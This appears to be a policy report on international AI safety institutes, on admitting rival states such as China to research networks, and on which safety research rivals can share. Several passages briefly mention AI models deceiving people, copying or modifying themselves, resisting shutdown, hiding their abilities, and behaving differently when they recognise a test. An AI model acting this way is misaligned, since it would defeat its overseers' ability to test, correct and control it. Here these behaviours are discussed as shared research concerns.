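- **June.** The administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models (Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).
- **August.** The NSA took a key role in the voluntary testing programme, and a senior official said it wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).
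- **September.** The White House had still not released the testing framework it finalised in August, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. Federal agencies were already facing a lawsuit over their silence about the tests, according to Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.
- **October.** The president put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force with 120 days to report on risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

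By November the centre had yet another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

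The stated mission of CAISI, the American institute, is now to lead *unclassified* evaluations of national security risks, which suggests that the NSA will handle the classified ones. If so, foreign partners will mostly deal with an institute that may not know the government's most important results. CAISI's agreements with developers increased from two in 2024 to five in 2026, but other countries can now see less of what it learns from them.

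### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China's closest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. It presents itself as the Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes. Its Chinese name translates roughly as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which describes it better because it is a coalition of existing organisations rather than a new laboratory.

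Its participants include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who advises the government on AI; and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. The Chinese AI Safety Network, an older body with a similar name, is a separate organisation in which Araujo and colleagues found little sign of government involvement.

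In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Elmgren and Guest concluded that the association had the government's support and that its main job was to represent China in international discussions of AI. It did not have a testing programme like the British institute's. Its members do the technical work under their own names. The Shanghai laboratory published risk tests of Chinese and American models in July 2025, and a year later CAICT launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models, as Tanner and colleagues report.

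The association is therefore better suited to scientific exchange than to securing access to Chinese models. It can bring Chinese scientists to a meeting, and its members can repeat a foreign test. Its links to ministries give foreign partners some assurance that Beijing approves of the contact. But the Cyberspace Administration of China is the regulator with real power over Chinese developers, and it requires security assessments before companies offer chatbots to the public. A foreign institute that wanted early access to a model from DeepSeek or Alibaba would need the company's consent and probably the regulator's too. The association could at most help to arrange that access.

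The association is also not fully independent of developers, because two of its members, the Shanghai laboratory and the Beijing academy, build AI models themselves. Western governments can fairly point this out, but their own institutes have similar ties to developers. An institute that wants results should approach a member laboratory for the technical work and the association for introductions. Any such project would have to run outside the network of institutes.

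### Ties to security services and industry

Many critics argue that an institute close to intelligence agencies or AI companies will lack credibility abroad. The British institute has ties to both. It recruits from intelligence agencies and technology companies. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in May 2026, had been chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic, though he sold his stake after joining.

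Defenders reply that no other kind of institute would get access to the models that most need testing. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws around the world. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States that received it for safety testing. The institute released its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. A developer that hands over a dangerous model, perhaps with its safeguards removed, wants to know that nobody will steal it. Some tests also require classified knowledge about weapons.

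The reply is right about security, but its case for intelligence ties is weaker. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to testing by the American institute in 2024, when it was a civilian safety body in a standards agency and the NSA had no leading role. The British institute had far more money and staff than most other institutes, and its government is a close American ally. Its money, its staff or that alliance could explain why it got access to Mythos. A developer needs a tester with secure computers, vetted staff and enough skill to be useful, and a civilian institute can have all three.

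The damage to credibility depends on whether a rival can repeat the test. When a model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the trained model, anyone with enough computing power can download it and check a published result, so Beaumont's career matters very little. Chinese engineers could not check the British findings on Mythos this way, so they had to decide whether to trust the institute. Privileged access is most valuable for the models whose test results outsiders cannot check.

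An institute's choice of what to publish probably harms its credibility more than its staff's past employers do. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's mission includes looking for hidden malicious behaviour in "adversary" systems and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of standards. The same page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, about a week after the reports that CAISI had to stop publishing on leading models. The assessment may be accurate, but it will lack legitimacy in Beijing while the centre publishes nothing about the newest American models.

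Britain's institute is a better example. It has publicly reported major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. It also gives away Inspect, its evaluation software, so a laboratory in Beijing can use it too. But most of the models it criticises are American, so Britain has less to lose by publishing these findings than the United States would. An institute that does secret work could go further by keeping that work in a separate unit and announcing, before it starts testing, which models from which countries it will cover and when it will publish the results.

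## Deciding which states to admit

Once several countries have AI safety institutes, their governments have to decide which institutes will work together. They can limit the network to a few capable allies, add a separate arrangement for a rival, let the rival's experts observe, or admit any state that wants to join. The choice affects whether a rival accepts the network's results as legitimate.

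### Four kinds of membership

A club of allies is quick to set up and easy to run. Ten institutes can agree on a test method in a few meetings, and members that already share intelligence can discuss tests that touch on weapons. Small numbers also help with secrecy. Suppose that each member has a 2% chance of leaking something sensitive in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among *n* members is then

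1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which comes to 18% for 10 members, 44% for 29 and 98% for all 193 members of the United Nations.

Secrecy is a weaker reason for excluding a rival than it seems. Institutes get access to unreleased models through their own agreements with developers, and Adan and colleagues advised the network of institutes not to extend that access to all its members. Some members have weaker computer security than others, and companies might stop cooperating if they knew test results would be shared widely. If members follow this advice, a rival inside the network would mostly see test methods, evaluation software and definitions of what counts as an incident.

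A club can also give the rival a limited place. Adan and colleagues proposed that core members should vote and have full access to shared resources, while associate members join working groups and have partial access but no vote. China could be an associate, which would let the others work with it on safety without taking up subjects such as human rights. Adan and colleagues thought temporary projects suited Chinese institutions particularly well, because cooperation that went badly would end with the project. However, Beijing might refuse to join without a vote on the work.

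Observer status requires less of everyone, because the network could invite a university centre, a laboratory or a single scientist without inviting the Chinese government. Adan and colleagues suggested Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who had both signed a paper on extreme AI risks with Western scientists, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which built a widely used evaluation platform called OpenCompass. An observer can tell officials at home that the testers were competent and honest, which helps the network's credibility. Having observers hardly improves its legitimacy, though, because China still has no say in what the network tests.

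Open membership gives a network the widest reach and the best claim to speak for everyone. It also makes the network slow, and members with very different skills may settle for what the least capable can manage. The quality of proposals can also suffer. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) reports that critics of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms standards, blame its loose procedures for poor or politically motivated proposals, and that some major American companies left.

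Rival states sometimes accept each other's work in a body with open membership. Capelouto (2026) reports in *Token diplomacy* that China led the drafting of UN rules on automated driving and that all the major car-making powers backed them. Carmakers want to sell in each other's markets, so every government had a reason to want shared rules. Governments have less reason to want a common test for dangerous AI abilities if they expect it to slow their own companies down.

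### How the network chose its members

Britain invited Chinese representatives to some meetings at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 but not others. China signed the declaration there and, as Fort notes, also attended the Seoul summit the following May. But the signatories of the Seoul Statement of Intent left China out and gave no reason.

American policy at the time suggests some reasons. Adan and colleagues observed that the United States in particular had raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI. Fort points to a wider American suspicion that Beijing tries to manipulate international organisations. CSIS recommended the network to Washington as a way to extend American leadership, since the practices its members agreed on would mostly affect American companies. The network would also bring American officials together with the EU's AI Office, which was about to write codes of practice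 for those companies. Chinese membership would have complicated these aims.

The Biden administration was also unenthusiastic about the open alternative. In the weeks before Seoul, UN delegations were negotiating a Global Digital Compact, and Devex's *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* describes a paper in which the US objected to a larger UN role. The administration probably wanted a group of allies for its own sake, whatever it thought of China. Still, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo hinted before the network's first meeting that Chinese scientists might be invited.

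The choice among friendly states is harder to explain. Germany and Italy signed at Seoul but did not become founding members, while Kenya became one without having signed. CSIS records no reason from the American secretaries who announced Kenya's place. Lacking an institute cannot have kept Germany and Italy out, because Kenya and Australia had none either. Adan and colleagues note that Germany and Italy took part through the European Union, but France could have done the same and still got its own seat. Perhaps the founders wanted to limit the number of European seats and to include an African country, since Kenya is the only African member.

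Adan and colleagues found that the network had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible. The lack of a procedure does more harm than any single admission decision, because states that don't know the criteria will guess at them. A Chinese official looking at the ten members could reasonably conclude that states are admitted for being friendly with the United States.

Chinese officials have complained about exclusion in general, without singling out the network. In June 2026 Zhou Haibing, deputy head of China's planning commission, said China rejected "closed and exclusive development models", according to China Daily's *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (2026). A month later President Xi warned against making AI development "a solo performance by a single country" and against governments putting their own security above that of others. Li Yong of the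 China Society for WTO Studies accused Washington of drawing a "digital curtain" to split the world market, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

Most of these complaints are about access to technology and markets, and safety research is a secondary concern. China's own openness also has limits. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Beijing was considering restrictions on foreign access to some of China's leading models.

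### Setting standards with or without China

Fort's paper is the most careful attempt to work out what each kind of membership is good for. It deals with technical standards, which are agreed ways of doing something, such as measuring a risk or reporting an accident. Standards are usually voluntary but can become binding if laws refer to them. Fort compares three groups that might write standards and rates each on its expertise, its perceived legitimacy and how quickly it can respond to new technology.

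| Who writes the standards | Response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, with or without the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| A global standards committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its outputs |

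Fort argues that if the network admitted only allies, like-minded governments could agree quickly on how much risk is too much, and other countries might then copy them. Fort compares this to the "Brussels effect", in which foreign companies follow European rules everywhere because they need the European market. The comparison is weaker now that the American government opposes "burdensome" rules abroad, because the allies' largest market is unlikely to make such standards binding. The network's first guide sets no risk thresholds. Adan and colleagues doubted from the start that the network should set them, because an acceptable level of risk is a question of values that testing cannot settle.

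**The allies and China.** Fort expects less agreement on values here but sees room for standards that build trust, such as a plan for what each side does after an accident. Fort foresaw that China might not want to join a forum full of American allies, and suggested that one American and one Chinese institute could negotiate alone. Something partly similar has happened. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on an incident-reporting line, which is close to Fort's example, although the institutes had no visible part in the deal. Fort had hoped for progress by the Paris summit of February 2025. A deal between two powers also excludes every other country, so a "medium" rating for legitimacy seems generous from the standpoint of Kenya or Brazil.

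The third group is open to everyone. It is a joint committee of two global standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. In August 2024 it had 39 participating and 26 observing members, with 31 AI standards published and 35 in preparation. Each participating country has an equal vote, and both Americans and Chinese are active in it. The committee is slow, and members typically revise a standard every five years. If the length of software tasks that AI agents can handle kept doubling every seven months, the slower of the UN panel's two estimates, it would grow about 380-fold between revisions. No test threshold would still be useful after that much growth, although a shared vocabulary might be.

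Interpretability, Fort's example for the global committee, is a poor fit. Fort's paper cites NIST's view that interpretability needs more basic research before anyone can standardise it, and it rates this committee lowest for expertise. The committee would do better to start with common terms, which Fort also recommends for it.

Fort thinks the three groups can work in parallel, with the allies drafting a standard and later submitting it to the global committee. This is the paper's most useful idea for gaining a rival's trust. A Chinese delegation would see the draft late, but could still amend it and vote on it. The allies would have to accept that the committee might change their text.

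### China's own organisation

The dates only partly support the view that WAICO is China's answer to its exclusion from the network. China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, before Bletchley and seven months before Seoul. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres calling WAICO a "natural development" of that initiative. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in July 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found little practical detail in the proposal but thought it showed an intention to shape the institutions that govern AI. Beijing would probably have wanted its own body even if the network had admitted it. Exclusion gave it a better argument for one, and it could recruit other governments that also felt left out.

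Twenty-nine states signed the agreement in July 2026. The Asset's *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* names most of them, and Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) confirms that Brazil was one of them.

- **Asia (12):** Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan.
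- **Africa (10):** Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia.
- **Latin America (4):** Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela.
- **Europe (3):** Belarus, Russia and Serbia.

By mid-August the total had reached 38. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, identifies eight of the nine newcomers: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. At least 13 of the 38 are in Africa, more than the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised would suggest.

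WAICO's founders included no member of the European Union, and the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia also stayed out. India was the only one of the five countries in BRICS before its expansion that did not join. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, only Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya were founders. Kenya is the only member of the network of institutes that has also signed up to WAICO.

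Critics disagree about how much China's AI diplomacy achieves. Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology whom Capelouto quotes, wrote that the efforts "don't have much substance". CEIAS, a Central European think tank, called Beijing's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" so far, though it considered Serbia's membership a warning to Europe. The US State Department, by contrast, attributes serious effects to Chinese partnerships. A spokesperson told Capelouto that they begin with promises and end in dependency on Chinese infrastructure and poor technical standards.

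Beijing replies that most countries have been shut out of AI and that China is offering them a way in. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI cooperation centres with bodies such as the African Union and the Arab League, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. The training would be welcome but modest. If WAICO's 37 other members shared all the places equally, each would get about 27 a year. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, points out that Washington has meanwhile closed USAID, its main agency for digital projects in poorer countries.

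China's AI models may be the best thing it can offer other countries. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, ranked behind only two American models on one index and cost much less to run than leading American systems. Chatham House sees such models as the basis of China's attempt to win over developing countries and set rules with their support.

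None of this is safety research. *China's WAICO proposal and the reordering of global AI governance* (Xu, 2025) openly calls the plan "a geopolitical signal". The commentary, which the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) published, also advises WAICO to begin with uncontroversial subjects such as climate modelling, disaster response and farming. This would be a sensible way to build habits of cooperation, but it would postpone the questions on which a rival's agreement matters most.

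### The American draft letter

The United States has its own list of partners, though for a different purpose. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI models, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026. A looser "AI Opportunity Statement" in June 2026 had 35 signatories.

On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to those 35 signatories, according to The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*. The full Reuters story, carried by The Jerusalem Post (2026), supports the claim that a letter was drafted, but not that the United States has told countries to choose. Reuters had seen the draft and spoken to an American official. In the draft, the department warned that Pax Silica membership was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with America's,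 and added, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." But the draft had no date and did not name China, and Reuters could not establish when officials would send it or whether they would change it first. ChinaTechNews reported five days later that it was still unsent. Tanner and colleagues count the United States among the 35, so the letter would go to 34 other governments at most.

Kazakhstan is the only state known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* described American pressure on the country in September, but it still belonged to both on 22 October, when RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* appeared. RUSI, a British defence think tank, attributes the decision to Kazakhstan's need for technology from both the United States and China. Its two national supercomputers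 run on American chips, and the first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. China supplies other parts of its system.

Reuters did not link the draft letter to the network of institutes, and Kenya is not a member of Pax Silica. But if Washington applied the same rule to safety research, it would weaken its own case. A Kenyan institute that had taken part in a joint test could describe the method at a WAICO meeting, and Chinese officials would have less reason to distrust that institute than an American or British one. To get its findings to a rival, a network should welcome members that the rival also trusts.

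### Developing countries' case for seats

Governments outside the two camps have reasons for wanting to join that do not depend on preferring China. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan told the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that "no country should remain only a consumer" of AI, and that every state should be able to build its own infrastructure and institutions. The UN scientific panel gave this argument some support when it found that the divide between countries comes from unequal power to influence AI's development as well as unequal access to the technology.

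In June 2026, sudden American export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models disrupted foreign companies and governments that relied on them. A country without a seat may get no warning of such a decision and no chance to argue against it. Chinese models are an alternative, but many of the officials and technology leaders Capelouto spoke to in Geneva were wary of them because the developers had not disclosed their training data and the models' answers on sensitive subjects tend to follow the Chinese government's position.

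Some of these governments have their own proposals. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that Costa Rica called in Geneva for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Countries would agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and ways of evaluating models in many languages. A network made up only of rich countries can miss problems in other languages, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Swahili or Khmer, and an institute needs speakers of those languages to find out. Chatham House thinks the UN process can help countries like Costa Rica work together but cannot constrain the United States or China.

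The main argument against admitting more states is that many governments put help with AI capacity ahead of safety, as they did in the UN consultations. *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes China as sharing the view that development deserves as much attention as safety. A network that admitted dozens of these governments might spend its small budget on training courses. Adan and colleagues suggest that regional institutes could each represent several countries, so that each country would not have to build its own. This would keep the network small, although neighbouring states would have to agree on who represents them.

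### Whether a seat has bought belief

Including a state makes the research more credible to its government if that government then acts on findings it would otherwise have dismissed. By that standard, inclusion has so far produced mostly attendance. China attended the Bletchley summit, signed its declaration, and has a seat on the advisory panel of the scientific report that came out of the summit, but no Chinese decision on AI can be confidently traced to its participation. The founders of the China AI Safety and Development Association may have wanted to take part in what China had seen at Bletchley, or they may have been reacting to the network's launch without them.

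China has had a similar experience as a host. Cameroon signed the WAICO agreement, yet the head of its IT agency told Capelouto that it was testing a model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe rather than a Chinese-built system. Three days before Tanzania signed, Capelouto quoted Nkundwe Mwasaga, who runs the country's ICT commission, as saying that America "leads the pack" and that China was "just catching up". Kazakhstan's two main language models are built on weights from the American company Meta. These governments wanted the possible benefits of membership and could sign without trusting Chinese technology or findings.

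Excluding rival states has not made networks more credible. The best evidence that including them can help comes from the rules on automated driving, where rival states helped write a text that their own companies would have to follow. Letting states attend without sharing in the work is unlikely to have the same effect, which is a reason to prefer membership in a joint project to observer status.

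The network could act on this without offering China full membership. It could announce that any government may join a given project if it names a technical body to do the work, tests at least one of its own country's leading models with the agreed method and publishes the result. Countries without such models could contribute people to test models in their own languages. China could probably meet these conditions through the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has already published risk tests of Chinese models. The American centre might find it harder because it has reportedly stopped publishing on leading models.

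## Choosing research that rivals can share without giving away an advantage

A joint project needs a subject that every participating government will let its scientists work on. Officials may fear that safety research will help a rival build stronger models. That danger is real, but it varies greatly by subject.

### How safety work makes models stronger

Sharing a safety technique can also give a rival a better product, as training from human feedback shows. In this method, people compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Developers use the method to teach models to refuse harmful requests, but it also makes models much better at doing what users ask. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained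 this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size that had not been trained on human feedback. The training also made models invent facts less often.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025) call such side effects "capability externalities" and look for research in which these effects, and other dangers of working with a rival, are small. They all work at Western institutions, so a Chinese reader may want to repeat the exercise with China's secrets in mind.

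### Four risks, four research areas

Bucknall and colleagues ask what a state could lose by cooperating, and they look for four risks:

- The research makes the most advanced models everywhere more capable, when the state would have preferred to keep those gains for itself.
- The rival gains more than the state does and closes the gap between them.
- The work exposes secrets about something other than AI. A study of how AI might attack a power grid, for instance, may require details of the grid's weak points.
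- The rival uses its access to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then check four areas of research for these risks. Verification means checking whether a claim about an AI system or its computers is true. Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for reporting accidents. Infrastructure covers shared computers and software, and evaluation covers methods for testing models.

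| Area | Advances all models | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Mostly unlikely | Unlikely if both sides already know the facts being checked | Possible, about chips and data centres | Possible, through backdoors |
| Protocols | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely if they avoid security topics | No direct route, but states may bend standards in their own favour |
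| Infrastructure | Possible, though the added effect may be small | Possible, but easier to notice on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | Likely without safeguards |
| Evaluation | Only indirectly, when developers chase a score | Possible, through methods that draw out a model's full ability | Likely for cyber and weapons tests | Low for shared datasets, higher for joint tests |

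Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols suit rivals better than infrastructure and evaluation, though they do not advise against work on the other two. Evaluation is less suitable partly because testers try to find the most a model can do. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Testers need such techniques, but developers can also use them to improve their products, and some have built this one in.

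Protocols are suitable for sharing because they consist mostly of what everyone already knows. A common definition of an incident is now urgent, because the incident line that the American and Chinese governments agreed on in September 2026 will work badly if they disagree about what an incident is. Bucknall and colleagues had recommended work on such a definition, and they also suggest comparing companies' safety frameworks. Chinese developers have material to contribute to that comparison, since 17 companies signed a set of safety commitments that CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, organised in 2024.

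Bucknall and colleagues leave the benefits of cooperation in each area for later work, so a topic could pass their test simply because it isn't valuable enough to steal. They also leave out methods for making models behave well, such as training from human feedback. These methods are a large part of safety research and probably the hardest part to separate from making models more capable.

### Working verification through the test

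Suppose two states agree to limit the computing power they use to train any one model, and their scientists want to design a way to check that each state keeps to the limit.

A method for counting the computing that went into a model is unlikely to make anyone's models stronger. Bucknall and colleagues make an exception for some mathematical methods of proving how a system behaves, which could reveal properties its developers had not known about.

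The rival also gains little if the method only confirms facts that both sides have agreed to disclose. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let others fly over their territory with cameras of a fixed, certified resolution. For example, an inspector who sees only the total computing used does not learn how the developer trained the model.

Exposing other secrets is a more serious problem. Scientists who design a counter inside a chip may need to know how the chip works, and inspectors who enter a data centre may see its security systems. Some proposed devices would work without knowledge of the specific chip, which would reduce the exposure but might not eliminate it.

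A dishonest partner could also build a flaw into the method that lets it pass the check while breaking the limit. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the method in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. Open development would also make the method more credible, because engineers in both countries could examine the design before their governments relied on it.

Verification therefore carries two risks, and its good result depends on the safeguards. Protocols look safer on the same evidence. The case for verification is that it offers more in return, because a state has little reason to trust a checking device that its rival designed alone. Rivals could start with subjects that need no visit to a data centre, such as marking AI-generated pictures so software can recognise them. Methods for proving how a whole AI system will behave are further off, and Bucknall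 and colleagues consider the existing ones inadequate for language models.

### Where the two sides fear the same things

A research topic that is safe to share can still fail if rival governments disagree about what counts as harm. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by officials and leading experts in both countries and found that people on both sides worried about AI escaping human control. A Chinese technical standard, for instance, included instructions for companies to watch for models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves.

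No American institute could adopt the same standard's definition of safety. The standard listed violations of "core Socialist values" among the main risks of generated content and required companies to suspend users who entered illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day.

This complicates the advice from Bucknall and colleagues, who suggest that rivals avoid cyber and weapons tests and study less sensitive matters, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. Tests for false or biased content reveal few military secrets, but American and Chinese officials would probably disagree about what counts as false or biased. Tests of whether a model resists being shut down or hides its abilities may be a better choice, since both sides fear that behaviour and neither has an obvious political stake in the results. But Wasil and Durgin looked for people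 who took extreme risks seriously, so their collection shows that the shared fear exists but not how common it is.

### The Singapore Consensus

Scientists from both countries have also agreed on a list of research priorities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting that Singapore held in April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Its eight-person planning committee included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark from North American universities, and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The committee drafted it from the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas, then revised it over several rounds of comments from the participants.

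A second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Its lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev. Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory joined the steering committee. Contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. The contributor list also includes staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office, but nobody from the American centre.

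The 2025 edition sorted research into three groups, and the 2026 edition added a fourth:

- **Risk assessment** covers how likely and how severe a harm is. It includes tests that still work when a model recognises that it is being tested.
- **Development** covers building systems that do what their designers intend, including open-weight models that keep their safeguards after release.
- **Control** covers watching a system in use and stepping in when it goes wrong.
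- **Societal resilience**, the new group, covers preparing for failures, for example by patching software faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA. The contributors separated it from control because growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough.

The 2026 edition also has a companion report on AI agents, whose ten principles include giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

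Both editions identify "areas of mutual interest", work that competitors can share with little disadvantage to themselves. The contributors' examples are certain verification methods, standards for managing risk, risk evaluations, and thresholds for deciding when a model is too dangerous. In 2026 they also said that countries share an interest in addressing the misuse of open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model that people around the world have downloaded.

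Sharing AI safety research between rival states has been compared to the way Boeing and Airbus exchange safety information. The comparison slightly overstates the similarity, because both manufacturers need approval from the same aviation regulators, who can ground an unsafe aircraft, while no regulator has authority over both the United States and China.

The contributors support their list by citing Bucknall and colleagues, who nevertheless put evaluations among the harder areas. The two views are compatible if the groups mean different things by "evaluations". Agreeing on how many times to repeat a test gives away little compared with showing a rival how to get the best attack code out of a model. The agreement between the two groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bengio and Mindermann contributed to both.

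The Consensus is most useful to a network as a list of proposals to choose from. Prominent Chinese scientists helped write it, so a proposal taken from it is harder to dismiss in Beijing as an American idea. But the Consensus does not mark every item that rivals could share, and its 2025 contributors took part as individuals, so a government would still have to check each project for itself.

### How often American and Chinese scientists work together

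American and Chinese scientists were writing safety papers together long before governments set up a network. Bucknall and colleagues compared how often AI safety papers by American researchers had co-authors in other countries, counting a paper with both Chinese and British co-authors once for each country. China overtook Britain as the Americans' most frequent partner in 2017 and still held that place in 2022, the last year with complete data. Most of the American papers had no foreign co-author.

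Newer figures cover each country's output but not joint work. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of CSET, trained a model to pick out safety articles from a database of hundreds of millions of publications. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation and 6,772 with at least one at a Chinese organisation. Chinese output grew by 365% over the period and American output by 66%. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, the definition of safety is very broad and the model sometimes picks the wrong articles. The count also leaves out work published only in Chinese, so it understates China's share.

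Studies of related fields do count joint work by American and Chinese researchers. In research on AI bias, *Whose fairness?* (2026) found 13 papers with both American and Chinese authors, compared with 29 with American and British authors. Those 13 were about 22% of the Chinese papers in the study but only 3% of the American ones. Across several branches of AI, *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that about 12.4% of all pairs of co-authors from different countries consisted of an American and a Chinese researcher, a larger share than for any other two nationalities.

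*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), a study of nearly 500,000 AI papers published between 1990 and 2021, found that a growing share of American papers had Chinese co-authors, while the share of Chinese papers with American co-authors had fallen since 2017. Both can happen at once if Chinese output grows faster than American output.

These numbers make it hard to argue that scientific contact between the two countries would be new and dangerous. But the numbers are poor evidence that the governments trust each other, because two professors can usually publish together without any minister having to believe their results.

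### How safer technology can make a race more dangerous

Even a purely protective discovery could backfire. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, uses game theory to study two states racing to deploy a risky technology. If the states have been holding back the most dangerous versions, making those versions safer can tempt the states to use them. Economists call this risk compensation. The extra risk-taking may cancel part of the safety benefit or, in some cases, outweigh it.

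In a simplified example, two states each choose between a cautious version of a technology and a powerful one. Each state loses 100 if there is a disaster and 30 if its rival wins the race. If both choose the same version, each has an even chance of winning, but a powerful version always beats a cautious one. Each cautious version adds 1 percentage point to the risk of disaster, and each powerful version adds *r*.

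Whatever its rival does, a state that switches to the powerful version raises its chance of winning by half, which is worth 15. The switch also raises the risk of disaster, so it pays only if

100 × (*r* − 0.01) < 15,

or when *r* is below 16%. Now suppose that scientists share a way to make the powerful version safer.

| | Risk from each powerful version | Cost of switching | Gain from switching | Both states choose | Total risk |
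|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sharing | 20% | 19 | 15 | Cautious | 2% |
| After a modest advance | 10% | 9 | 15 | Powerful | 20% |
| After a very large advance | 0.5% | Less than 0 | 15 | Powerful | 1% |

The modest advance halves the danger of the powerful version, but both states then start using that version, so total risk rises tenfold. Total risk would fall below its original level only if the advance brought *r* below 1%.

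The result depends on the states being cautious to begin with. If the harm from losing were 60 instead of 30, switching would be worth 30, and both states would use the powerful version even at a risk of 20% each. The same modest advance would then cut total risk from 40% to 20%. Sharing protective methods is therefore safest when bitter rivals are already taking the worst risks, which is also when governments are least willing to share.

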